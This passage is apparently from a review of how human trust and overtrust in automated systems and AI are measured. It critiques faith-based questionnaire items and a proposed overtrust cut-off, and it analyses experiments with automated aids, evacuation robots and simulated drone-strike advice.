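| Believes the system over oneself when unsure | 5 | 4 |
| Has faith in the best solution | 6 | 4 |
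| Is confident in unusual advice | 3 | 5 |
| Feels certain without a reason | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 22 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The pharmacist and her colleague have the same score but seem to trust the program in different ways, which a researcher who looked only at the mean would miss. She agrees with the three items that are easiest to justify and rejects the other two. He is neutral about the first three but leans towards agreeing with the other two, which are about believing odd advice and feeling certain for no reason. If the program is excellent, her answers could be those of a well-calibrated user, while his suggest that he does not distinguish between good and bad grounds for trust.

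An average over all 25 items would hide even more. If the pharmacist gave each of the 20 non-faith items a 5, her overall mean would be 4.88. Raising all five faith ratings to 7 would increase it only to 5.4. Her mean could also reach 5.4 if she instead liked the program a little more and found it easier to follow.

There is also no score at which faith becomes overtrust. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between a measurement and the threshold people use to judge it. They point out that a 90% success rate might be a bad sign in a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but would be miraculous in a spinal surgeon. Similarly, a mean score of 4.4 might be too high for a program that misses half of all dangerous combinations and too low for one that misses one in 10,000.

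The rating scale and the program's accuracy share no units, so a researcher cannot compare them directly. The researcher could instead ask the pharmacist how many of 100 dangerous drug combinations she expects the program to catch, then compare her answer with the program's record. Asking the same question about drugs new to the market could show whether she expects too much of the program in unfamiliar cases.

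### Faith in other questionnaires

Before Madsen and Gregor wrote their question about faith, Muir had written one about how much faith operators had that a system would cope with all its future states. The supplementary materials give it with a scale from 1 to 10. The question is about the machine, not the operator's doubts, so a researcher could put the machine into unusual states, count how many it handled, and see whether the operators with the most faith had expected too much. But few complex machines can cope with every possible state, so a rating of 10 would nearly always be too high.

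In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) used Madsen and Gregor's faith items to measure purpose, one of Lee and See's headings for trust, alongside performance and process. Their 88 participants performed a flight task while responding to an imperfect warning system, and rated their trust in the system on a lightly revised version of Madsen and Gregor's scale. The reliability items measured performance, and the understandability items measured process. Later papers cite this version as the scale of Chancey and colleagues (2017).

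The relabelling has some theoretical support, because Lee and See connect purpose with faith and with benevolence, the belief that another party means well. But none of the five faith items mentions the designers or their intentions. A person might agree with all five because they doubt their own ability, or because they assume that computers do not make mistakes.

Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, object that two dimensions of trust can overlap without one being a substitute for the other. They drew on earlier questionnaires to write 21 items, seven for each of Lee and See's headings. Of the seven purpose items, two were about the system's intended use and its limits, three were about faith, and two were about benevolence. They then decided which items to keep using factor analysis, which, like principal components analysis, groups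 items by how people answer them.

In this selection, Cui and colleagues kept the best-solution item in the 14-item version of their questionnaire, for people who have not yet used a system, but dropped it from the 11-item version, for people who have. In the first study, 326 people rated a highly automated car that none of them had used. In the second, 300 people rated a less automated driving system, which about a fifth had used, and phone navigation, which nearly all had used.

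Even where the item was kept, it fitted its group less well than the other faith and benevolence items did. In the first study, it was almost as closely related to the performance and process group (0.71) as to its own (0.77). Respondents may have treated it partly as a question about ability, perhaps partly because the Chinese wording uses an ordinary word for believing where Madsen and Gregor wrote of having faith.

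Experience may also change what the item measures. People who have used a navigation app for years can judge from its record whether it usually finds the best route, while people who have never been in an automated car have no record to go on. However, the two versions were tried on different products, which may partly explain the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by questioning the same people about one product before and after they use it.

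The selection is also evidence against using faith items to measure purpose. The items about intended use and limits did not group with the faith items in any of the analyses. Before use, they grouped with items about performance and process. Cui and colleagues conclude that recognising what a system is for differs from feeling that it is on one's side.

As a result, a person can raise their trust score on the Chinese questionnaire by agreeing with either of two nearly opposite items. One is about using a system within its limits, which is cautious, and the other is about trying it on a problem that may lie outside them, which could lead to misuse. The risk of such a trial depends on how much harm a failure could do. Trying a robot vacuum cleaner on a thick rug is a reasonable way to find out what it can do, but a driver should not test an automated car's limits on a busy road.

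A benevolence item may be a better sign of overtrust than any of the three faith items. Respondents who agree with it accept that the system has some bugs but still believe it will work without problems and will not hurt them. A calibrated user could agree only if they had reason to think the bugs were harmless.

### From "a decision" to "the system's actions"

Madsen and Gregor's best-solution item suits a program that gives advice. A researcher studying automated cars might adapt it by changing what the respondent is unsure about from "a decision" to "the system's actions". The item would then describe doubt about the machine rather than about the respondent's own judgement.

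A user who is unsure about a decision does not thereby have a reason to think worse of the system. For example, a traveller may not know which of two trains is faster, but this is no evidence against the program that compares them. But when a user doubts a machine's actions, that doubt may be evidence against the machine. If a car brakes on an apparently empty road, the driver has some reason to suspect an error, and must discount that reason to keep faith in the car. Agreement with the adapted item is therefore a stronger sign of overtrust.

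It is still not proof, because the car may have detected something the driver could not see. If eight of ten such stops turned out to have a good cause, a driver who knew this would be right to assume that the next one probably did too. A driver who had never learned the cause of any of them would have no such grounds, but might give the same rating.

The two versions might also identify different people. If Lee and Moray are right that people compare their trust with their self-confidence, low self-confidence should raise agreement with the original item more than with the adapted one. A researcher who changed the wording could not assume that earlier findings about the item still applied.

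The rest of the sentence would also need to change, because an adviser can provide a solution, but a car that is braking has already acted. A clearer item might describe a driver who does not understand why the car is braking but assumes there is a good reason. An item about a driver who lets the car keep braking would instead measure reliance, since a driver might do that out of surprise or lack of time.

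Two of Cui and colleagues' faith items come close to the adapted version. In one, the respondent is not sure whether the system can handle a problem but will try the system anyway. In the other, the respondent is not sure whether the system is available in some setting but still expects reasonable help from it. Both concern doubt about the system's limits, so they are closer to overtrust than an item about an undecided user is. Neither describes a machine that is already doing something its user does not understand.

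### Whether the items measure faith

Hoffman and colleagues question whether "faith" is the right name for Madsen and Gregor's five items, which seem to them to be about reliance and uncertainty. They also think that believing advice without certainty is essentially the same as another questionnaire's statement about being confident in a tool and thinking that it works well.

Faith, as Rempel and colleagues described it, goes beyond the evidence, so an item that measures it must leave room for doubt. The mention of uncertainty is therefore not a strong reason to object. The two statements are also less similar than they appear. A bookkeeper may think that a tax program works well and still look up the rules whenever she is not certain that its answer is correct.

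Most of the items describe belief, confidence or a feeling of certainty rather than reliance. The student who relied on an AI at 2 AM would probably have disagreed with these items. But Hoffman and colleagues have a point about the item on believing the system "rather than myself", which comes close to describing choosing its answer. Madsen and Gregor might not have minded, since their definition of trust included willingness to act on a system's advice.

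Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that the groundless-certainty item is about the user's mental model, or their picture of how the system works. A person may feel certain a program will solve a problem because they believe computers can solve anything. This person has a reason, though a bad one, and a researcher would learn more by asking what the person thinks the program can do. The answer might also show which mistaken belief to correct.

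The name "faith" affects how people interpret the scores. It suggests belief without evidence, so a high score can look like a fault before anyone has examined the system. If researchers called the same items "belief under uncertainty", they would have more reason to check how often the system was right in uncertain cases before saying that anyone overtrusts it.

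## Whether faith scores detect overtrust

Overtrust depends on both the person and the system, but a faith score describes only the person. Two doctors who use different programs to read X-rays could have the same faith score and expect the same accuracy, even though one program is much better than the other.

| | Doctor with the better program | Doctor with the worse program |
|---|---|---|
| Mean faith score (out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
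| X-rays the doctor expects the program to read correctly | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| X-rays the program reads correctly | 98 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Result | Undertrust by 3 points | Overtrust by 35 points |

A researcher who had only the faith scores could not tell which doctor was overtrusting the program.

A defender of the faith items could reply that everyone in an experiment usually works with the same system. Its accuracy is then the same for all of them, so the people who trust it most are also the most likely to overtrust it. Researchers could use the scores to rank people by overtrust, but not to determine where overtrust begins.

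This defence fails when people use different systems. If *T* is a person's trust and *C* the system's capability, both in percentage points, overtrust is *T* − *C*. Suppose that the accuracy of the systems has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, and that people misjudge it by errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, unrelated to the accuracy itself. The correlation between trust and overtrust is then

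5 / √(15² + 5²) ≈ 0.32,

so trust accounts for only about 10% of the variation in overtrust. If people's errors were as large as the differences between systems, the correlation would be 0.71. High trust is therefore a worse sign of overtrust when people are good at judging systems, because most of those with high trust then have good systems.

Trust ratings follow a system's quality when its faults are obvious. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car working well and working badly, then gave them the most widely used trust questionnaire (Jian and colleagues, 2000). The good chatbot received a mean trust rating of 4.57 out of 7 and the bad one 2.00. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 67% of people who saw the good chatbot rated it above 4, compared with about 5% of those who saw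 the bad one. Nearly all the ratings above 4 would then have come from people who saw the good chatbot.

But the faults were very easy to spot. The bad chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Users lower their ratings only after they notice errors, and overtrust does the most harm when errors go unnoticed.

### Whether faith is a separate part of trust

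The faith items can detect overtrust only if they measure something that questions about reliability do not. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, using data from 129 students who had each taken part in one of four flight-simulator experiments. The students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm system helped them monitor gauges. They filled in both Jian's questionnaire and Chancey's version of Madsen and Gregor's, which uses the faith items to measure purpose.

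Yamani and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers group as a theory predicts, and found that performance, process and purpose were three separate factors. People also answer the purpose items consistently. In Chancey's own data, the five purpose items had an alpha of 0.93, which means an average correlation of about 0.73 between them.

This is good evidence that the faith items belong together. It does not establish what they have in common, because factor analysis shows which items people answer alike but not why they do so.

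The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust items had small to medium relationships with all three of Chancey's factors, and Jian's distrust items had none. In one of the four experiments, a harder tracking task lowered trust on Chancey's questionnaire but not on Jian's. In another, giving students a third task raised trust on Jian's questionnaire but not on Chancey's. A designer testing whether a new display reduces trust could therefore get different answers from the same users, depending on the questionnaire.

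In a third experiment, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), the alarm system was 70% reliable. When the tracking task was harder, students gave the system lower ratings for performance and process, but not for purpose. The system was equally reliable in both conditions, so the lower ratings did not reflect any change in it. Perhaps the busier students saw less of what the system got right, or were frustrated and blamed it.

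The purpose ratings may have stayed steady because faith is a general belief about a system, which a difficult half-hour does not change. That would be useful, because a researcher would not mistake a tired user for a distrustful one. But it could also be that people's answers to the faith items hardly respond to anything that happens while they use a system. If so, a user's faith score might barely change after a software update made the system worse, and a researcher who relied on the score would miss the resulting overtrust. The ratings may also have changed by too little to detect.

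To decide between these explanations, researchers need to change the system while keeping the workload constant. Chancey and Handley changed the system, and their results suggest that faith in it changes with its errors, at least when the stakes are high.

### Faith and what people do

The alarm systems in Chancey and Handley's experiment were 90% or 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. Chancey and Handley distinguish compliance (responding to an alarm) from reliance in a narrow sense (carrying on as normal while the system is silent).

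Participants complied less when there were more false alarms, and trust mediated this effect, meaning that false alarms went with lower trust and lower trust with less compliance, which could account for at least part of the effect. Missed problems made participants less willing to rely on the system's silence, but the evidence was against trust mediating this effect. When Chancey and Handley examined the three kinds of trust separately, purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but only among participants for whom the risk was high. In the same group, process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance.

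This is direct evidence that people's answers to the faith items are related to what they do. But compliance includes responding to real alarms as well as false ones. Suppose a system gives 100 alarms, 60 of them real, and people with high faith respond to 90% of the real alarms and 60% of the false ones, while people with low faith respond to 70% and 40%.

| | Real alarms answered (of 60) | False alarms answered (of 40) |
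|---|---|---|
| High faith | 54 | 24 |
| Low faith | 42 | 16 |

Faith predicts compliance well in this example, but the people with high faith may be behaving more sensibly. They deal with 12 more real problems in exchange for eight unnecessary responses. If a response takes ten seconds and an unanswered alarm could destroy an engine, the people with low faith are making the mistake.

The result for silence also counts against using faith scores as a general test for overtrust. If faith has little to do with how people respond to silence, faith scores may fail to identify people prone to omission errors like the ones Skitka's students made.

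Other comparisons of ratings with behaviour give modest correlations, from Patton's average of .15 for trust to .425 for people's ratings of their own reliance. If ratings and behaviour were both normally distributed, a researcher using the ratings to predict who would be in the top half of users for reliance would be right about 55% of people at the lower correlation and 64% at the higher one, compared with 50% by chance. Neither correlation separates following good advice from following bad advice, so the ratings might be even worse at predicting overreliance.

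A better test uses errors the researchers know about. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give plausible but false information. Participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival, summarised an article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's finished work. Participants also rated the chatbot on statements from Jian's questionnaire, so the study recorded attitudes and mistakes for the same people.

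Its records of what participants did on screen suggest that ratings may predict mistakes poorly partly because trust can change during a task. In the ranking task, Liu and colleagues found that nine participants with high overreliance paused for a long time, then typed and revised questions to the chatbot. One participant disagreed with the chatbot and discussed the reasons with it, but said "it convinced me." This person would probably have given a low trust rating during the disagreement and a higher one afterwards, so a rating taken before the discussion would not have predicted the error they went on to accept.

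Timing matters in driving studies too. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each made four short drives in a simulated automated car. During each drive the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely, sometimes without a warning, and the driver was supposed to take over. Drivers trusted automated driving less after the experiment than before it. Whether the car gave a warning affected their ratings between drives more than the amount of traffic did.

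The fall in trust suggests that the drivers had expected the car to do better, which is some evidence that they had overtrusted it. But they may equally have started with a reasonable view of automated cars in general and then learned that this one was faulty. To find out whether trust ratings predict a late takeover, a researcher would need to compare ratings from before the first failure with how drivers responded to that failure, because by the second drive they already knew what might go wrong.

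### Distrust, inapplicable items and shorter scales

Someone can believe in a system and be wary of it at the same time. Jian's questionnaire has seven items about trust and five about distrust, such as suspicion of the system. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −.95 between the two sets and treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings.

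Scharowski and colleagues found that a model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted their data better than a one-dimensional model, which fitted badly. The two-factor model still missed one of their criteria, with an error index of .103 where they wanted less than .06. They accept that people may answer negative statements differently from positive ones, which could produce two factors even if trust and distrust were opposites. But Yamani and colleagues found the same division, and there is also a practical reason to keep the scores separate.

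A newcomer who has hardly used a chatbot might give it a mean rating of 2 out of 7 for both trust and distrust. An experienced user who trusts the same chatbot to write poems but not to find references might give it means of 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. Reversing the distrust ratings gives both people an overall mean of 3.67, even though the newcomer has no firm view of the chatbot and the experienced user may be well calibrated.

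Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire has no distrust items, so a researcher who uses it alone cannot identify users who combine faith with caution. A nurse may have faith that a program will provide the best treatment plan and still check every dose, because a wrong dose could kill a patient. Jian's distrust items were unrelated to the purpose factor, so a high faith score does little to predict whether a person is suspicious of the system.

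Some items do not make sense to the people answering them. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) described a robot guiding people out of a burning building and let participants mark items as inapplicable. Nearly half of those asked whether the robot was "principled" said the word could not apply to any robot. Others answered such items anyway. One participant could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way often strongly agreed that it was genuine. This raised the robot's trust score even though they did not expect it to do anything particularly well.

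In a second study with 126 people, average scores were about the same whether or not participants could mark items as inapplicable. Inapplicable items may therefore matter little when researchers compare groups, but they matter more when researchers interpret one person's answers. Participants were more likely to choose "neither disagree nor agree" for items that many others had found inapplicable, so that answer did not always mean moderate trust.

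Chita-Tegmark and colleagues did not test Madsen and Gregor's items, but some of them could cause the same difficulty. A user who has never received unusual advice from a program has no experience to base an answer about it on. If the user chooses 4 out of 7, a researcher might read the answer as moderate faith.

Researchers who want to ask about trust repeatedly during a task need fewer items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reduces Jian's 12 items to three, on whether the user is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two studies, 182 and 180 people read about a virtual assistant that was good or bad at its job, or that did or did not act with integrity. Scores on the short version distinguished the good assistant from the bad one and predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's recommendations.

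These results make it a convenient measure of general trust, but the researchers selected its items in a way unsuited to finding overtrust. They preferred items that correlated strongly with the rest of the questionnaire and with people's intention to use the system. An item that distinguished unfounded from justified confidence would probably correlate less strongly with the others, so this method would tend to remove it. The three remaining items have an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so they are nearly the same question.

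Intention is also easier to predict than behaviour. Participants rated their trust and their intention within minutes of each other, after reading the same description, and had no advice to act on. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* recommends further studies of what people do.

### A proposed cut-off for overtrust

Even a good measure of trust needs a threshold to classify people as overtrusting. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose one for the Human-Computer Trust Scale in *How Much Trust is Enough?*. The scale has nine items, rated from 1 to 5, about a system's competence, its benevolence, its risks and the legal protection available to users. They classify a mean of 3.61 or more as overtrust and 2.30 or less as undertrust.

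Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about paying by facial recognition. Participants watched a two-to-four-minute video about the technology, filled in the questionnaire and chose one of seven descriptions of their own trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". Beltrão and colleagues assumed that trust should usually be moderate to high, so they treated complete trust as a sign of overtrust.

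They then compared the questionnaire scores of people who had chosen different descriptions. Where neighbouring groups did not differ reliably in both surveys, they merged them, until only four groups remained:

- People who completely distrusted the technology.
- People who were not sure.
- People who trusted it moderately.
- People who trusted it completely.

The group with complete trust had a mean score of 3.68 in the police survey and 3.67 in the payment survey. Beltrão and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for this group's mean and placed the threshold just above its lower end of 3.60.

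"I mostly trust it" was one of the original seven descriptions but is not one of the final four labels, so the people who chose it must have ended up in either the moderate group or the complete one. Beltrão and colleagues regard mostly trusting a system as appropriate. If these people ended up in the complete group, the threshold for overtrust is based partly on answers from people whose trust was, by this standard, about right.

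Using a confidence interval is also a problem because it shows how precisely the researchers know a group's average, not how widely individuals vary, and it narrows as they question more people. The published figures for the police survey imply a standard deviation of about 0.54 in the complete-trust group. If scores were normally distributed, about 45% of that group would fall below the threshold, and roughly one in six people with moderate trust would fall above it. Classifications based on the threshold would therefore often fail to match even people's own descriptions of their trust.

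The cutoff is also easy to reach. A mean of 3.61 across nine items requires a total of at least 33 out of 45. A person who gives six items a 4 and the other three a 3, after the risk items are reverse-scored, scores exactly 33. This person has expressed mild approval of the technology and would count as overtrusting it.

The deeper problem, as with the two doctors, is that Beltrão and colleagues did not measure how accurate either technology was, and participants judged the technology from a video. The threshold would be the same for a payment system that misidentified one customer in ten and one that misidentified one in a million. Two of the nine items concern laws and regulations, so a person who moved to a country with better legal protection could cross the threshold even though their higher trust would be justified.

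Beltrão and colleagues present the ranges as a starting point for interpretation, not a standard, and warn researchers against overinterpreting them. They acknowledge that the method involves much subjective judgement, that the two technologies are similar, and that further research must establish whether the "adequate" range is adequate. They also note that average scores were close to the scale's midpoint of 3, and that merging the groups may have contributed to this. The ranges may help a designer notice that users' first impressions are unusually favourable, but they cannot show that those impressions are wrong.

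### Measuring overtrust directly

Poor measurement also limits research on how to correct trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed studies of ways to improve calibration and found that the method of measuring it often made the effects hard to interpret. A training course that lowers everyone's trust by the same amount will help people who overtrust a system and harm those who do not. Researchers cannot separate these effects using an average trust score.

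Suppose a researcher asks the pharmacist who uses the drug-warning program about established and new drugs separately. The researcher then tests the program on 100 dangerous combinations of each kind and counts how many of its failures the pharmacist catches.

| | Established drugs | New drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations she expects the program to catch | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Combinations it catches | 96 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
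| Overtrust | None | 25 points |
| Program's failures that she also misses | 1 of 4 | 28 of 35 |

Her faith score of 4.4 out of 7 applied to both columns. The separate questions show that she judges the program accurately for established drugs but greatly overtrusts it for new ones.

People make such distinctions when researchers ask about particular situations. Before their simulated drives, 64% of the participants in Correa-Jullian and colleagues' study agreed at least slightly that they would trust an automated car's decisions. When asked about handing over the driving in bad weather, 40% agreed and 32% disagreed.

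The researcher must measure the program's accuracy on the kinds of cases the pharmacist handles. A manufacturer might report that the program catches 95% of dangerous combinations, but if its tests used mostly established drugs, this figure would make the pharmacist's expectations about new drugs look reasonable even if they were too high.

Her behaviour provides separate information. She might know how poor the program is with new drugs but miss its failures because of a long queue. Or she might overtrust it and still catch most of its failures because the hospital requires a second check. Better information about the program would help in the second case but not the first, where she needs more time.

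Observing enough failures is difficult when a system is accurate. To see 20 errors, a researcher would need about 50 cases from a program that is right 60% of the time, but about 1,000 from one that is right 98% of the time. Planting errors, as Liu and colleagues did, saves time but makes the system less accurate, and participants who notice the errors may start to trust it less. The researcher should therefore ask for ratings both before and after the first planted error, and include the planted errors when calculating the system's accuracy.

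With such data from many pharmacists, a researcher could test whether the faith items predict overtrust better than questions about reliability do. If faith is belief that goes beyond the evidence, the faith items should have their greatest advantage with new drugs, because pharmacists have seen the least of the program's performance on them. If the faith items predicted overtrust no better than the reliability items even for new drugs, researchers would have little reason to treat a high faith score as a warning.

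## Experiments with automated aids and robots

In an experiment, researchers decide when a machine will fail, so they can count how often people make a mistake by relying on it. The earliest experiments on trust in automation used simulated factories and cockpits, where a mistake only spoiled a batch or lowered a score. More recent ones use robots, some of which lead people towards a simulated fire or gunman. Participants may follow the robot because they trust it, or because they trust the researchers to keep everyone safe.

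### Manual or automatic control

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray asked operators to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they had to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own control. Faults disrupted automatic control at some times and manual control at others.

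John Lee's model fits operators' choices closely, but the fit does not show how much trust minus self-confidence contributed. Operators tend to stay in their current mode, which already makes their choices easy to predict. If an operator makes 60 runs and changes mode six times, someone who predicted that each run would use the same mode as the last would be right about 90% of the time without knowing anything about trust.

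Trust and self-confidence therefore need to predict the six changes. The theory would probably do worse on this test, because operators whose manual control was failing seldom switched to automatic. The choice could also affect the ratings, since an operator who has just left a pump on automatic may report trusting it partly to be consistent.

Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar plant and varied how well an automatic pump worked. Operators used the pump when they trusted it, worked by hand when they did not, and checked it less the more they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence in the pump lowered their trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's output.

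Muir and Moray's operators extended their distrust from one function of a component to another, but not to a separate component. In later work with AI, however, Biswas and colleagues found that people carried their estimate of an AI's accuracy from one task to an unrelated one. Muir and Moray's operators could see that the machines were separate, which is harder to see when one program does every task.

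Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between trust and use, whereas the average correlation in Patton's review was only .15. Study design may explain part of the difference. Muir and Moray followed the same operators while the pump ranged from good to very bad, so both trust and use could change. A study that questions many people once about a single system mostly compares their temperaments and how they use a rating scale. The plant experiments are therefore better evidence that a person's reliance changes with their trust than that more trusting people rely more on machines. They also involved few operators, who had only their score at stake.

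### Monitoring automation that seldom changes

People who hand a task over to automation still have to notice when the automation fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They asked 24 non-pilots to do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored gauges and corrected faults. The automation corrected a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults for some participants, and alternated between these two rates every ten minutes for others.

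Participants caught 33% of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants monitored only the gauges and caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

Better automation can therefore produce worse results overall. If 33% is the right figure for the version that handled 87.5% of faults, the automation and the person together missed

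0.125 × 0.67 ≈ 8.4%

of all faults. The varying automation handled only about 72% on average, but its users caught most of the rest, so together they missed

0.28 × 0.18 ≈ 5.0%.

This does not justify making automation less reliable, because people who must catch more than a quarter of all faults themselves have less time for anything else, and in many jobs a delay in catching a fault has serious consequences. But designers who make automation more reliable will overestimate the benefit if they assume that people will monitor it as well as before.

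The experiment recorded which faults people caught but not where they looked, so it cannot show whether someone who missed a fault had stopped checking the gauges or had looked at them while thinking about the fuel. For the reasons Moray gave, a low detection rate also does not establish that people checked less than they should have. However, the two groups had the same other tasks, so workload alone cannot explain why they differed.

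### When an aid contradicts the instruments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight-task experiment in which students could check an automated aid against instruments that were always right. According to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report and followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

Later summaries sometimes give higher rates. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) give about 55% for omission errors and nearly 100% for commission errors. These rates resemble results from a separate study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) and may come from it. Qadir and Mumtaz also say that people with the aid performed worse than people without it, but Skitka's students with the aid did better overall.

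Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions and disregarded the rest, so most of them must have checked the aid sometimes or noticed a contradiction by chance. If they had followed nearly every wrong instruction, the simplest explanation would be that they had stopped checking.

It is less clear what the students did before each error, because the totals count all commission errors the same. Some students may have followed an instruction without reading the gauges, while others may have read them but trusted the aid more. A clearer display might help the first group, but the second would need a reason to believe the gauges.

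### A robot in a staged fire

In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants through a real building to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. Artificial smoke then set off a fire alarm, and when the robot pointed the way out, all 26 followed it.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students, and the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it gave bad guidance, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one. In the meeting room, participants filled in a survey about robots and had an article to read, so they were not expecting an emergency.

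Robinette and colleagues also ran smaller trials in which the robot failed in other ways. For some participants it seemed to break down before the fire, and for others it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. R&D World reports that, of the 42 participants in the main experiment and smaller trials combined, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked emergency exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the smaller trials did. People were evidently more likely to doubt the robot when its failure was more obvious or more recent, but the groups were too small to establish which kind of failure mattered most.

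The 100% result is less conclusive than it looks because only 13 people had seen the robot make mistakes. If 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing it make mistakes, all 13 people would still follow it in about one in 18 such experiments.

Following the robot was also not clearly the wrong choice. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where the researchers worked, the smoke was in the hallway participants had come in through, and the robot pointed towards another exit at the back. Participants might have gone that way to avoid the smoke, whether or not they trusted the robot. Researchers could separate the two motives by giving another group only a cardboard arrow pointing to the back exit and counting how many people followed it. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because it had no visible way out.

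### When mistakes do reduce trust

The same laboratory had found the opposite result in a computer game. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Participants had to escape a maze that looked like an office, either to earn a bonus for speed or to "survive" within a time limit. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide.

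In the first round, the robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. The share of participants who reported trusting the robot fell by 53% after it performed badly. Reported trust correlated strongly (.745) with participants' choices about whether to use the robot. If half of the participants had trusted the robot and half had used it, a correlation of this size would mean that their answers about trust matched their choices in about 87% of cases.

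This is a much closer match than most studies of automation find, perhaps partly because of the questions. Participants first chose whether to use the robot and later answered whether they had trusted it when choosing. They also rated the statement that their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. Questions like these encourage people to describe their trust in a way that justifies their choice.

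The choice of mistakes matters even more. Robinette and colleagues dropped several others after a pilot study because participants took too long to notice them. When the robot searched everywhere except the exit's location, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it got stuck against a wall near the exit, participants did not understand that it had failed. The finding that one mistake greatly reduces trust therefore applies to mistakes that people recognise. The pilot study suggests that participants could have kept trusting a robot with less obvious faults for much longer.

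Wagner and Nayyar later varied both the robot's record and the other evidence available during an emergency. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) summarises the results. Online participants followed a robot to a virtual meeting room, where an emergency began. The robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right, and some saw a crowd running to the left. Either one robot led the person all the way, or a series of robots stood at corners and pointed. The table gives the share of people who followed the robots' guidance.

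| What participants had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots at corners point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led people all the way, an earlier mistake by the robot reduced the share who followed it by 15 percentage points if there was no crowd and by at least 33 points if there was one. People may trust a machine despite an earlier mistake, and remember the mistake only when something else suggests that the machine is wrong. If so, warning people that a robot has made errors may have little effect unless they can also see another way to go.

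The comparison between columns suggests that the share of people who follow a robot reflects more than trust in its knowledge. Far more people followed when the robot stayed with them, even when its record was the same. Some may have found it easier to follow a moving robot than to remember directions, and others may have been reluctant to walk away from it.

These results also make the staged fire harder to interpret. If people who had seen a mistake followed the robot at the online rate of 60%, all 13 would follow it in fewer than one in 700 experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The experiments also differed in the realism of the smoke, the presence of a physical robot and the choice of exits, any of which could have mattered. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that some of their own experiments conflict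 with their theory of trust.

### Reversing a decision to use force

A robot can also change people's minds about what they have seen. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports two experiments in which people identified targets for simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was a friend or an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their decision.

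The experimenters warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but did not tell them that its opinions were random. According to the Houston Herald, 135 people took part in the first experiment and 423 in the second. In both, people reversed their decisions in most cases where the robot disagreed. *Study* (2024), a press release from UC Merced, where the research took place, reports that about two-thirds of participants let the robot change their minds.

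Random advice can only make a competent person worse. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, and people reverse a share *q* of their answers when the robot disagrees, their final accuracy on a choice between two options is

*a* − *q*(*a* − ½).

Someone who starts at 70% accuracy and gives way in two-thirds of disagreements ends at about 57%. UC Merced reports a larger fall, from about 70% to about 50%. The 57% estimate assumes that people give up right and wrong answers equally often, so participants may have given up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Rounding could also explain part of the difference.

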